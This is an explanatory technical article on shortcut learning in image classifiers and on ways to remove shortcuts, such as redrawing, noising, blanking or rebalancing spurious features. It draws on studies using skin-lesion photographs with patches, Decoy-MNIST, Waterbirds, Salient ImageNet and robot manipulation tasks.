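# Randomising spurious features to remove shortcuts, and its cost when there are many

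## Shortcuts and the features a model should ignore

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. Shortcut learning is a common failure in which the classifier learns a rule that fits the examples for some incidental reason and fails once that reason is gone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes chest X-ray models that relied on hospital identifiers to diagnose pneumonia and image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag.

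A much-studied example comes from dermatology. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign photographs, and none of the malignant ones, show a coloured sticking plaster beside the lesion. A plaster has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but every lesion with one in this collection is benign, so a neural network trained on the photographs in the ordinary way learns to rely on it.

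Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on the same data and scored it separately on three groups of photographs. It correctly classified 96.5% of benign lesions with a patch and 79.6% of cancerous lesions, but only 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch. The mean of the three is 77.3%, which largely hides the low accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

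The harm from this reliance is less certain than the reliance itself. Heo and colleagues point out that the patched photographs are consistently at a lower scale and may be easier to classify regardless of the patches, so the patches may not explain the whole 40-point gap. The damage also varies with the network. It was very small in the larger network that Rieger and colleagues used, which had already trained on millions of everyday photographs. On test images without patches, that network had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one, compared with 0.88 for a network trained without patched images.

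In this example, the lesion's appearance is a *core feature*, a part or property of the input that the intended rule uses. An *irrelevant feature* is one the intended rule should ignore, such as the patch or the make of the camera. An irrelevant feature is *spurious* when it correlates with the label in the training data. The patch is spurious, but the camera would not be if the clinics used the same ones for every patient. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation changes. Here the shortcut is a model's rule "patch, therefore benign", not the patch itself.

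A *mask* is an annotation that marks which parts of one input are irrelevant, here the pixels of the patch. Rieger and colleagues generated their masks automatically, using a standard algorithm to cut each photograph into segments and then selecting those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst. It is 55.9% for the small network above. Label and patch together would define four groups, but there are only three because no malignant lesion in the collection has a patch. As a result, nobody can measure the worst error this shortcut could cause, a missed cancer, without editing the photographs.

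Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. When sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, a lake in the background is spurious if the label should follow from the bird's body, but if the label should follow from the habitat, the lake is core and the body is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses this example to separate correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a representative sample of bird photographs will contain that correlation. The correlation with skin patches seems to be an accident of who took which photographs, though collecting more photographs from the same source would not remove it.

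### Why ordinary training permits a shortcut

Ordinary training searches for the parameters θ of a model f that minimise the average loss over N labelled examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the output is. The loss depends only on the outputs and labels, not on which part of xᵢ the model used. Suppose one rule uses the core feature, another uses the spurious one, and both give the right label with the same confidence on every training example. Their losses are then equal, so minimising the loss does not favour the rule that uses the core feature. This is usually called underspecification, meaning that the data do not determine which rule the designer intended.

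Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy dataset in which two different rules each classify every image correctly. Each image is a five-by-five grid of pixels in four possible colours. In the first class, the four corner pixels share one colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ from each other. In the second class, neither holds. Since either rule is enough, the labels don't favour one over the other. The network nevertheless learned the corner rule every time the researchers trained it from new random parameters. When they penalised its use of the corners, it switched to the other rule, which shows that it was able to represent both.

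For the skin data, Rieger and colleagues gave the benign and malignant classes equal total weight in the loss. None of the malignant photographs has a patch, while about half of the benign ones do, so under this weighting an unpatched lesion is about twice as likely to be malignant as benign. Unless the lesion alone determines the class in every case, a model that leans towards "malignant" whenever the patch is missing gets a lower average loss than one that ignores patches. The same lean produces errors on benign lesions without a patch, the group on which the network of Heo and colleagues did worst.

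Even when both rules fit, networks often learn the simpler one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. A shade of grey that stands for a digit is easier to learn than the many ways people write that digit. Heo and colleagues trained a network on images that pair a handwritten digit with a simple colour cue, then changed the cue at test time. Accuracy fell to 15.1%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits, and they take this as confirmation of simplicity bias. The result is good evidence that the network used the cue, but weaker evidence that it did so because the cue was simpler. The cue was also more reliable, since it matched the label exactly in training and handwriting is sometimes ambiguous.

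According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the core features, and also when the core features are noisier than the spurious ones. There are also reports of models relying on shortcuts that were no easier to learn. Very large models may reduce the loss on the few training examples that lack the spurious feature by memorising them, without using the core feature.

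### Four datasets and how each one tests for shortcuts

Much of the evidence on remedies comes from four image datasets. In each, the researchers know which feature is spurious, and the test breaks its link with the label or disturbs it. The four tests do this in quite different ways.

Decoy-MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Ross and colleagues added a four-by-four-pixel grey square to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square is a fixed function of the digit in the training images (255 − 25y for digit y) and random in the test images. Their network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in the test on the plain digits, but 99.6% in training and 55% in the test with the squares.

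Later papers kept the name but sometimes changed the design. Heo and colleagues found that all methods did about equally well on the earlier version, and they made a harder one in which the decoy fills half of the image and swaps places with the digit at random. At test time, the decoy corresponds to some other digit. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) went back to a small patch in a corner in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. The accuracies below are all for ordinary training, with no remedy.

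| Paper | Decoy | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 4 × 4 square in a random corner | two small hidden layers | 55% |
| Rieger and colleagues | grey patch in a random corner | convolutional | 60.1% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | small patch in a random corner | one hidden layer | 63.9% |
| Heo and colleagues | half of the image | three fully connected layers | 15.1% |

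A remedy that scores 70% would be a large success in the last row and a modest one in the row above it. Scores on Decoy-MNIST can therefore be compared within a paper but not across papers. This holds even where the design looks the same, because the networks also differ.

The spurious feature in the ISIC photographs is the patch, and the test leaves the images unaltered. Rieger and colleagues report results on all the test photographs and on those without patches, while Heo and colleagues report the accuracy for each group. Every test image is a real photograph, but the groups may differ in ways other than the patch, such as the scale of the photographs.

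The plant phenotyping data contain images of sugar beet leaves, and the task is to tell healthy leaves from those that researchers had infected with a fungus. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera, and it reached 99% accuracy. They found this suspicious because the task is hard. Heatmaps of what the network used highlighted the agar, the jelly on which the leaf lay.

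No photographs of the same leaves on other backgrounds were available, so the test replaces the background with a constant average value. Accuracy on the same leaves was 81% with the average of the background regions, but 50%, which is chance for two classes, with the average of the whole image. The training images had no flat backgrounds, so part of either drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the image rather than the loss of the shortcut. Heo and colleagues also fill the background with an average over whole images, and with ordinary training they report accuracy of 71.3% on average and 54.8% on the worse of the two classes.

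*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) adds masks to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Singla and Feizi wanted to find spurious features without guessing them beforehand. They used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, because single neurons in the last hidden layer of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction and showed crowd workers the images that activated each neuron most strongly. The workers judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself or to something else, such as the fingers in pictures of plasters, and called 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious. The neurons' activation maps then served as masks for 52,521 images. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), covered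 all thousand classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs were spurious, with at least one in 357 of the classes.

The test adds random noise to the spurious region, rather than removing it, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from noise on the core region. For a standard network and the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features reduced accuracy by more than 40%, and noise on any of the core features reduced it by less than 5%. Heo and colleagues summarise the comparison in a score called relative core sensitivity. If a is the accuracy with noise on the spurious region, b the accuracy with noise on the core region, and m the mean of the two, the score is 100 × (a − b) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)), and the best value is 100. Their own test used only six classes and about 600 images, so small differences in this score may not be reliable.

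### What counts as one feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for things of very different sizes. In the formal definitions of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a feature may be a raw pixel or a higher-level attribute such as the colour of a bird's wing. The number of irrelevant features, D, depends on which definition is used. For a skin photograph with a patch in it, D is 1 if the only irrelevant feature is whether a patch is present. If each pixel counts as a feature, a patch covering a tenth of one of the 299 by 299 pixel photographs that Heo and colleagues used would make D about 8,900.

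Counting attributes and counting pixels are both valid, but the two counts behave differently. Attributes can vary separately. A photograph may contain a plaster, a ruler, both or neither, and each further attribute of this sort doubles the number of possible combinations. The pixels of one plaster appear and disappear together, and all carry the same information about the label. The corner square in Decoy-MNIST is the extreme case, with sixteen pixels of a single shade. A claim that some remedy becomes impractical as D grows may therefore be true for only one of the two counts.

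The 630 spurious pairs in Salient ImageNet are a count of attributes, which is probably too low because the researchers examined only five neurons per class. Masks mark pixels instead, so they suit features with a place in the image, such as a plaster or a patch of agar. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals without a location, such as a person's gender or race.

Someone who knows which features are irrelevant can resample them in the data independently of the label, so that they no longer predict it. Another option is to leave the data unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows when the model's output depends on the features a mask marks as irrelevant.

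## What randomising a feature does to the training data

Randomising a feature can mean any of several changes to the data, with quite different results, and the differences are easy to see in the skin photographs. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used a slightly different copy of the ISIC collection, in which 46% of the benign photographs and, again, none of the malignant ones have a patch.

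### Four operations on the skin patch

*Redrawing* a feature means replacing its value with one drawn independently of the label. For the patch, this means tossing the same biased coin for every photograph, benign or malignant, and editing the image to match the result. If the coin lands on "patch" 46% of the time, about 1,165 malignant photographs gain one. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes a way to add patches. For each photograph of a melanoma, a type of skin cancer, the researchers picked five random photographs with patches, cut the patches out along existing outlines and blended them in. They did this to test models that were already trained.

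*Additive noise* is a random amount added to a feature's value, here to each pixel under the mask. The patch becomes speckled but stays where it was. Even noise strong enough to hide the original colours leaves a block of static that appears only in benign photographs. When Heo and colleagues trained with noise on the patch, worst-group accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training.

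*Blanking* gives the feature the same value in every example, in this case "no patch". Nauta and colleagues did this by inpainting, in which a second network fills a hole in an image with plausible content. They trained that network only on photographs without patches so that it would fill the holes with skin. The masks from Rieger and colleagues did not always cover the whole patch, so Nauta and colleagues enlarged every mask before inpainting, in case the network used the leftover coloured pixels to restore the patch.

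*Rebalancing* changes how much each photograph counts in training without altering the photograph itself. It usually gives more weight to rare combinations of label and feature. But reweighting can't help when a group is empty, as it is for malignant photographs with a patch. The benign photographs with patches could still be dropped, as *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* does for its unbiased training set, but here that would discard 46% of the benign photographs.

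The first row below gives the counts of Nauta and colleagues, and the others follow by arithmetic.

| Training data | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,973 | 10,325 | 0 | 2,506 |
| Redrawn (46% coin) | about 8,973 | about 10,325 | about 1,165 | about 1,341 |
| Additive noise | 8,973 (noisy) | 10,325 | 0 | 2,506 |
| Blanked | 0 | 19,298 | 0 | 2,506 |
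| Rebalanced by dropping | 0 | 10,325 | 0 | 2,506 |

Blanking and dropping both remove the correlation, but they also remove every patch, so the network never learns that a patch can appear beside a cancer. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant test photographs, the ordinary classifier's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it catches) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The sensitivity of the classifier they retrained on inpainted photographs still fell from 0.839 to 0.512. Inpainting the same spots instead caused no comparable drop, so the drop came from the patches and not from covering the skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier may be unreliable on patches because it had seen none in training. Redrawing would have avoided this, but they did not train a classifier on redrawn data for comparison.

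### The independence argument

Write y for the label, c for the core features and s for the spurious feature. Redrawing keeps the joint distribution of y and c, and draws s from some distribution q that does not depend on either. The edited data then follow

p′(y, c, s) = p(y, c) q(s)

Dividing by p′(c, s) = p(c) q(s) gives the probability of the label given everything in the input:

p′(y | c, s) = p(y, c) q(s) / (p(c) q(s)) = p(y | c)

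Once c is known, s adds no information about the label. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. The average log loss is lowest when the predictor outputs the true conditional probability, which on the edited data is p(y | c), so the best predictor ignores s. Any other predictor's average loss is higher by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between p(y | c) and its output.

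If the two classes have equal total weight, a lesion whose appearance fits both equally well has no chance of being malignant in the original data if there is a patch, and about a 65% chance if there isn't. After the patches are randomised, the chance is 50% in both cases.

The division works only where q(s) is above zero. Blanking puts all of q on "no patch", so the equation does not constrain the output on photographs with a patch, which fits the low sensitivity that Nauta and colleagues measured. The argument also describes the best predictor with unlimited data. In a finite collection, some correlation between patch and label will remain by chance, though randomising the patch again each time a photograph is used in training reduces it. Keeping unedited photographs in the training data brings back part of the original correlation.

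### Redrawing as an intervention

In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior*, the patches in the ISIC collection come from a study of moles in children, which placed large coloured patches beside healthy lesions. Photographs from that study were therefore both benign and likely to show a patch, which makes the study a confounder, or common cause, of the two. In a real intervention, clinicians would toss a coin to decide whether to place a patch beside each lesion, regardless of the lesion or the patient.

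Collecting new data in this way is rarely possible. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, asked when an edit to existing images can replace it. They assume that a hidden confounder affects both the label and the source of the data, which they call the domain. The label determines some features of the image, such as shape, and the domain determines others, such as colour. If g is the process that turns features into an image, the edit must satisfy

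edit(g(c, s)) = g(c, s′), with s′ random

Editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the feature before the picture was made. This condition is called intervention-augmentation equivariance, where "augmentation" refers to data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the examples.

Ilse and colleagues' experiments with rotated digits show that the range of a random rotation can determine whether it redraws the angle or only adds noise to it. Each domain has its own fixed angle. Adding a random angle from the full circle is a redraw, because the total is uniformly random whatever the original angle was. Adding at most 15 degrees either way is only additive noise. A classifier trained to recognise the domain after each edit was correct on 92.6% of images when the range was 15 degrees either way, 69.8% at 90 degrees either way, and 51.7% with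 the full circle. Guessing among the three domains would give roughly 33%, so the images still contained some information about the domain, perhaps partly because the domains had different mixes of digits.

Ilse and colleagues used the same measurement to choose an edit. They tried ten candidates, such as changes of brightness, hue or scale, and selected the one that made the domain hardest to recognise, along with any statistically tied with it. For the rotated digits they selected rotation, which reduced domain accuracy to 64.7% on average, while the colour edits left it above 98%. Training with random rotations then raised accuracy on unseen angles from 85.7% to 95.9%.

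The coloured digits experiment tests the independence argument more directly. Colour agrees with a two-valued label on 80% to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy, while training with random hues and small shifts of position reached 74.1%. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach about 75% at best. The method for selecting edits contributed little to this result. Domain accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% for all ten edits, close to chance for two domains, so the ranking depended on tiny differences.

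Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) give a more general version in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. In their model the input causes the outcome, whereas Ilse and colleagues treat the image as an effect of the label, but both place much the same requirement on the edit, that it must not change the outcome. Akbar and colleagues treat the edit as a *soft* intervention, which changes the process generating the input without necessarily removing all of the input's dependence on the confounder. The bias shrinks when the edit acts along spurious features, but some may remain. A soft intervention describes additive noise better than a full intervention does.

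### What can go wrong

The edit must leave the core features intact. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their edits at once instead of only the selected ones, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.5% on the rotated digits and from 74.9% to 58.8% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They argue that some combinations destroy features that the label causes. Random rotation was harmful on PACS even by itself. Animals usually stand upright in pictures, which helps to recognise them, so turning a dog on its side can do damage even though the label is still correct. With skin lesions, a pasted patch may cover the lesion, and Nauta and colleagues discarded 131 of their 492 malignant test photographs for this reason. Damage of this kind lowers accuracy, but it does not by itself restore the shortcut if it affects both classes equally.

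The new value must also be independent of the label. Suppose someone pastes a patch into every malignant photograph and leaves the benign ones unchanged. With equal class weights, a lesion with a patch now has a 68% chance of being malignant and a lesion without one is certainly benign, so the patch still predicts the label, but in the opposite direction.

Matching the rates across the two classes is not enough either. If 46% of malignant photographs receive a patch at random and the benign ones keep their own, patches are equally common in both classes. But the patched benign photographs are consistently at a lower scale, as Heo and colleagues observed. Among photographs at the usual scale, a patch would then be more common beside malignant lesions and would again help predict the class. The equation requires s to be independent of y and c together, so patches must be reassigned at random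 in the benign photographs too.

Other features may carry the same information as the redrawn feature s. If r is such a proxy, redrawing s gives p′(y | c, s, r) = p(y | c, r), so the best predictor still uses r. The scale of the photographs and the look of children's skin could both be proxies for the patch. Editing the patches also doesn't remove rulers, which are a separate shortcut in the same data. In a very rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and their networks learned to use it.

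Nauta and colleagues found that their retrained classifier correctly classified 99.3% of benign photographs whose patches they had inpainted, but only 58.6% of those that never had a patch. They suggest that patches tend to occur beside lesions that are more clearly benign. But a classifier that used a proxy for the patches, recognising photographs from the children's study by some other sign, would produce the same gap.

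The effect of randomising only some spurious features is easier to see in artificial data. Ilse and colleagues fitted a linear regression with five core and five spurious dimensions, adding strong noise to different numbers of the spurious ones. All five needed noise for the error to match that of a regression on the core features alone. Adding noise to at least three still gave a lower error than adding none, even when some of the core dimensions also had noise.

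The edit itself may also leave a trace that the classifier learns to use. In the retraining experiment, every inpainted photograph was benign, so the classifier could have learned to rely on signs of inpainting instead of the patch. Nauta and colleagues checked this by inpainting random regions of test photographs that had no patch. Sensitivity fell from 0.868 to 0.793 for the retrained classifier and from 0.902 to 0.870 for the ordinary one. They see little evidence that the classifier associates inpainting with benign lesions. The larger fall after retraining is consistent with a weak association, but it might also mean that the retrained classifier relies more on parts of the lesion that the inpainting sometimes covered. If the problem arises, they propose including randomly inpainted images in training. Redrawing can also leave a trace. If only malignant photographs have pasted patches,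 the pasted edges reveal the label, so benign photographs should receive pasted patches as well.

Finally, the feature must be irrelevant. A background can be good evidence about an animal, particularly when the animal is hard to see. If a distant silhouette over open water could equally be a landbird or a waterbird, and 90% of the birds over water are waterbirds, a classifier that uses the background will be right 90% of the time. If training on redrawn backgrounds has made it ignore the water, and the two kinds of bird are equally common overall, it can only guess. Redrawing therefore reduces accuracy where the correlation still holds and makes results more reliable where it does not.

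### Augmentation as feature manipulation

The independence argument concerns what the edited data contain. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue instead that augmentation works by changing how easily a network learns each feature. In their example of black-and-white photographs where most cows stand on grass, blurring weakens the fine texture of the grass much more than the shape of the cow, so the network is more likely to learn the cow. The grass still appears in the same photographs, so its correlation with the label is unchanged.

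They support this with a mathematical model of gradient descent, the standard procedure that reduces the loss in many small steps. Each training example contains one of K core features and a strong burst of random noise of its own. The network can fit an example by learning its core feature or by memorising its noise. Leaving out a factor common to both, the times required are roughly

- 1/ρₖ to learn a core feature present in a fraction ρₖ of the examples
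- n/σ^q to memorise an example, where n is the number of examples, σ the strength of the noise and q ≥ 3 a constant of the network

The network therefore learns a feature only if ρₖ is well above σ^q/n, and memorises examples with rarer features. Shen and colleagues prove that, without augmentation, the network can classify every training example correctly and still be wrong on nearly half of the new examples with rare features. If augmentation makes all K features equally common, the error on new examples is close to zero. The proof covers a two-layer network with a special activation function, a specific stopping time and inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples.

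The proof for spurious features is only a sketch. In it, the network learns such a feature at a speed proportional to the difference in the feature's frequency between the two classes. This difference is 0.46 for the skin patch. A full redraw reduces it to zero, so on both accounts redrawing should stop the network from learning the shortcut.

The two accounts predict different results when an edit makes a feature harder to learn but leaves it predictive. Shen and colleagues tested this on small photographs of cats and dogs. They added a fixed row of random pixels to some of the images, always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. During training they moved the row up or down by at most two pixels and left the rest of the image unchanged. In two of their three set-ups, the positions for cats and dogs stayed well apart, so the row still revealed the class wherever it appeared.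 Accuracy on test images without the row could still improve, which the independence argument gives no reason to expect. This is fairly direct evidence that ease of learning matters, though it comes from one network and an artificial feature.

The results of Ilse and colleagues on PACS could support either account. Randomly changing colours raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%, but a classifier could still tell photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches apart about 96% of the time, so clear signs of the domain remained. The colour changes may have made those signs less useful to the network, or colour may have been the only sign that did much harm.

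The accounts also differ when the redraw is perfect but a core feature is rare. The best predictor on the edited data would use that feature, but a network trained by gradient descent may instead memorise the few examples that have it. If that happened with an unusual form of melanoma, redrawing the patch would remove the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise the cancer.

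## Results when the shortcut is known

When researchers know the spurious feature and can edit it, they can train one network on the original data and another on edited data, then compare the two on examples where the correlation no longer holds. Researchers have done this for photo backgrounds, small decoy squares and the length of a chatbot's answers, but Nauta and colleagues did not do it for redrawn skin patches.

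### New backgrounds and missing objects

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, start from photographs in which someone has marked the object with a box or an outline. They make two kinds of edited copy. One keeps the object and its label y but replaces the background. The other keeps the background, fills in the place where the object was, and has the label "not y". With both kinds of copy, the loss for one photograph is

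L = −log P(y | original) − log P(y | same object, new background) − log(1 − P(y | same background, no object))

The last term is large when the network gives an empty lake a high probability of being a waterbird.

Backgrounds were replaced with random noise, their own pixels in shuffled order, or a background from another photograph. Objects were replaced with plain grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles cut from the background, or content from an inpainting network. The background swap differs slightly from a redraw because the new background always comes from a different class. The training data still includes objects on backgrounds from their own class, because the unedited photographs stay in it.

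They compared these edits with an explanation penalty, a term in the training loss that here grows with the input gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel) outside the object. There were three datasets:

- ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes with 5,045 training photographs each. Its test sets paste each object onto a background from its own class or from another class.
- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. In the flipped test set, every bird is on the wrong one.
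- Caltech Camera Traps contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The harder test set comes from locations that do not appear in training.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs, except for the camera traps, where it gives the area under the curve (AUC) and guessing scores 50. The background edit is noise for Waterbirds and shuffled pixels for the others. Tiles replace the object in the camera-trap images, and inpainted content replaces it in the others.

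| Training | ImageNet-9, own-class background | ImageNet-9, other-class background | Waterbirds, flipped | Camera traps, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 51.5 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Explanation penalty | 71.4 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Object removed | 68.7 | 53.3 | 85.6 | 70.4 |
| Background edited | 73.8 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 70.8 |
| Both edits | 71.5 | 58.2 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Both edits and penalty | 72.5 | 58.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |

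On ImageNet-9, an ordinarily trained network was 19.5 points less accurate when the background came from another class than when it came from the object's own class. Both test sets consist of pasted images, so traces of the pasting don't explain the gap. Shuffling backgrounds during training raised accuracy by 5.6 points with other-class backgrounds and by 2.8 points with own-class backgrounds, so the gap only narrowed to 16.7 points. Chang and colleagues suggest that the additional pictures of each object help the network learn the object. Removing the object instead gave a smaller gain in accuracy but narrowed the gap further, to 15.4 points.

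Another of their measurements supports this. They replaced each original background with one from a specific other class and recorded how much the predicted probability of that class rose. The increase was 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with removed objects. Removing objects therefore reduced reliance on the background the most, although it was not the most accurate single edit.

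Removing the object worked best on Waterbirds, perhaps because there are only two classes. "Not a waterbird" then means "landbird", so every image of a waterbird on a lake gets a counterpart, an empty lake that counts as a landbird. But using both edits lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 94.8% on images with matching backgrounds, where the old correlation holds.

The choice of fill also mattered. Replacing the bird with noise or shuffled pixels instead of inpainted content reduced flipped accuracy to 73.2% and 71.7%, below ordinary training. Static is easy to recognise, so the network could learn to associate it with "not y" without learning anything about the lake. Tiling was the worst fill on ImageNet-9, with 46.5% accuracy on other-class backgrounds, but among the better ones on the camera traps. Chang and colleagues recommend trying every fill, which requires examples in which the correlation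 is already broken.

On the camera traps, the gains from single edits were too small to count as clear improvements. Swapping backgrounds raised the AUC from 70.2 to 70.8, but scores varied by about a point between runs. Chang and colleagues report the swap only for this dataset, and left it out on ImageNet-9 because the test sets there are constructed the same way, which would have given the swap an unfair advantage. A swap can only reuse backgrounds from the training locations, so the network never sees anything like a new location. The independence argument does not cover new locations, because it constrains the output only for values of the feature that the edit can produce. The lighting and the view of the animal may also change at new locations.

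The penalty did better than any single edit on the camera traps but worse than the best edits on the other two datasets. Its results depended heavily on its strength. On ImageNet-9, a strong penalty moved the network's explanations onto the object about as much as shuffling backgrounds did. But when the background came from one specific other class, accuracy was 45.9% with the penalty, 53.3% with shuffling and 47.5% with ordinary training. An explanation that highlights the object is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify the object correctly on a new background.

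### Texture, and noise at ImageNet scale

In a well-known earlier experiment, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) edited pictures to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a cat with elephant skin, a standard network assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The researchers then created Stylized-ImageNet using style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another while roughly preserving its outlines. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on the repainted pictures.

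Fur is a real property of cats, not an accident of data collection. The researchers treated shape as the core feature when they chose to edit texture. That choice is useful when textures will change after training, but it is a disadvantage when the texture is clear and the outline is not.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* tested additive noise on a much larger scale, with 1,054,221 training images in all thousand classes. For an image x with a core mask c, which is 1 on the core region and 0 elsewhere, the network trains on

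x* = x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

where z is Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The noise therefore covers everything outside the core region, not just the parts that crowd workers called spurious. The researchers chose this because they had many more core masks than spurious ones. Where no mask is available, c is 1 everywhere and the procedure is ordinary training.

The masks have to depend on the class as well as the image. For example, a feature that looks like a mountain is spurious for the classes "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "mountains", "valley" and "volcano". Removing mountains from every photograph would therefore remove a core feature of the last three classes.

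Constant noise reduced accuracy on clean images, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them. They also tried an explanation penalty, alone and with the noise. The results below are averages over four runs. The last column is relative core sensitivity, where 100 is best.

| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
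|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 62.4 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 69.2 |
| Penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 63.3 |
| Noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 75.9 |

Noise alone raised accuracy on images with noise outside the core by 7.2 points, but results varied by 6.4 points between runs. The combination raised it by 11.8 points and varied less between runs, without lowering accuracy on clean images.

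The gain is harder to interpret because the test uses the same kind of noise as the training. General resistance to noise is unlikely to explain it, since accuracy fell when the noise was on the object. But the network may have learned to ignore whatever part of an image is noisy. This would raise accuracy with noise on the background and lower it with noise on the object, even if the network used clean backgrounds as much as before. Testing the same networks on images with swapped backgrounds would help to show whether they rely less on backgrounds or only ignore noisy regions.

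### Masks that train a robot's attention

Robotics researchers have used masks for a similar purpose without editing images. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, work with large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Such a network needs further training on demonstrations of each task, and may then fail when an unrelated object is on the table.

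Sun and colleagues first trained a small network to produce a mask marking the robot, the relevant objects and other regions that matter for the task. During the further training of the main network, they added a loss term equal to the squared difference between this mask and the main network's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of the image. This makes the method closer to an explanation penalty than to randomisation.

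The experiments covered four robot networks and eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each task. The harder test added three to five unrelated objects to the table, with random positions and materials. For a network called π0.5, the average success rate rose from 41% to 71% with these objects and from 83% to 88% without them. On five tasks using a real arm, with 30 attempts per setting, the average success rate with distracting objects rose from 27% to 53%.

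These are large improvements, but the experiment differs from the others in two ways. First, the unrelated objects did not appear in the simulated demonstrations, so they could not have predicted the right movement. The test therefore measures how well the robot copes with unfamiliar clutter, which may or may not involve shortcuts. Second, Sun and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary training. They could have also trained a robot on demonstrations with random objects added by the program used for the test, which would have shown whether masks work better than randomisation here.

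### Corrections from a user

The methods so far need a mask for every image before training starts. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, propose instead that a person corrects the classifier while it learns. Their method, CAIPI, repeats the following steps:

1. Train a classifier on the examples that have labels.
2. Choose an unlabelled example, typically one on which the classifier is unsure.
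3. Predict its label and compute an explanation. Teso and Kersting use LIME, which varies the parts of an input, such as the words of a document, and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.
4. Show the example, the prediction and the explanation to the user. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts. If both are right, the user does nothing.
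5. For each marked part, make c copies of the example in which that part is different and the label is the same.
6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, and start again until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

One correction produces c × |C| new examples, where C is the set of marked parts. Teso and Kersting call these counterexamples. If a user marks five words in a document and c is 3, the correction adds 15 documents to the training data. Each counterexample changes only one marked part, so if two of the marked words both indicate the class, every counterexample still contains at least one of them unchanged.

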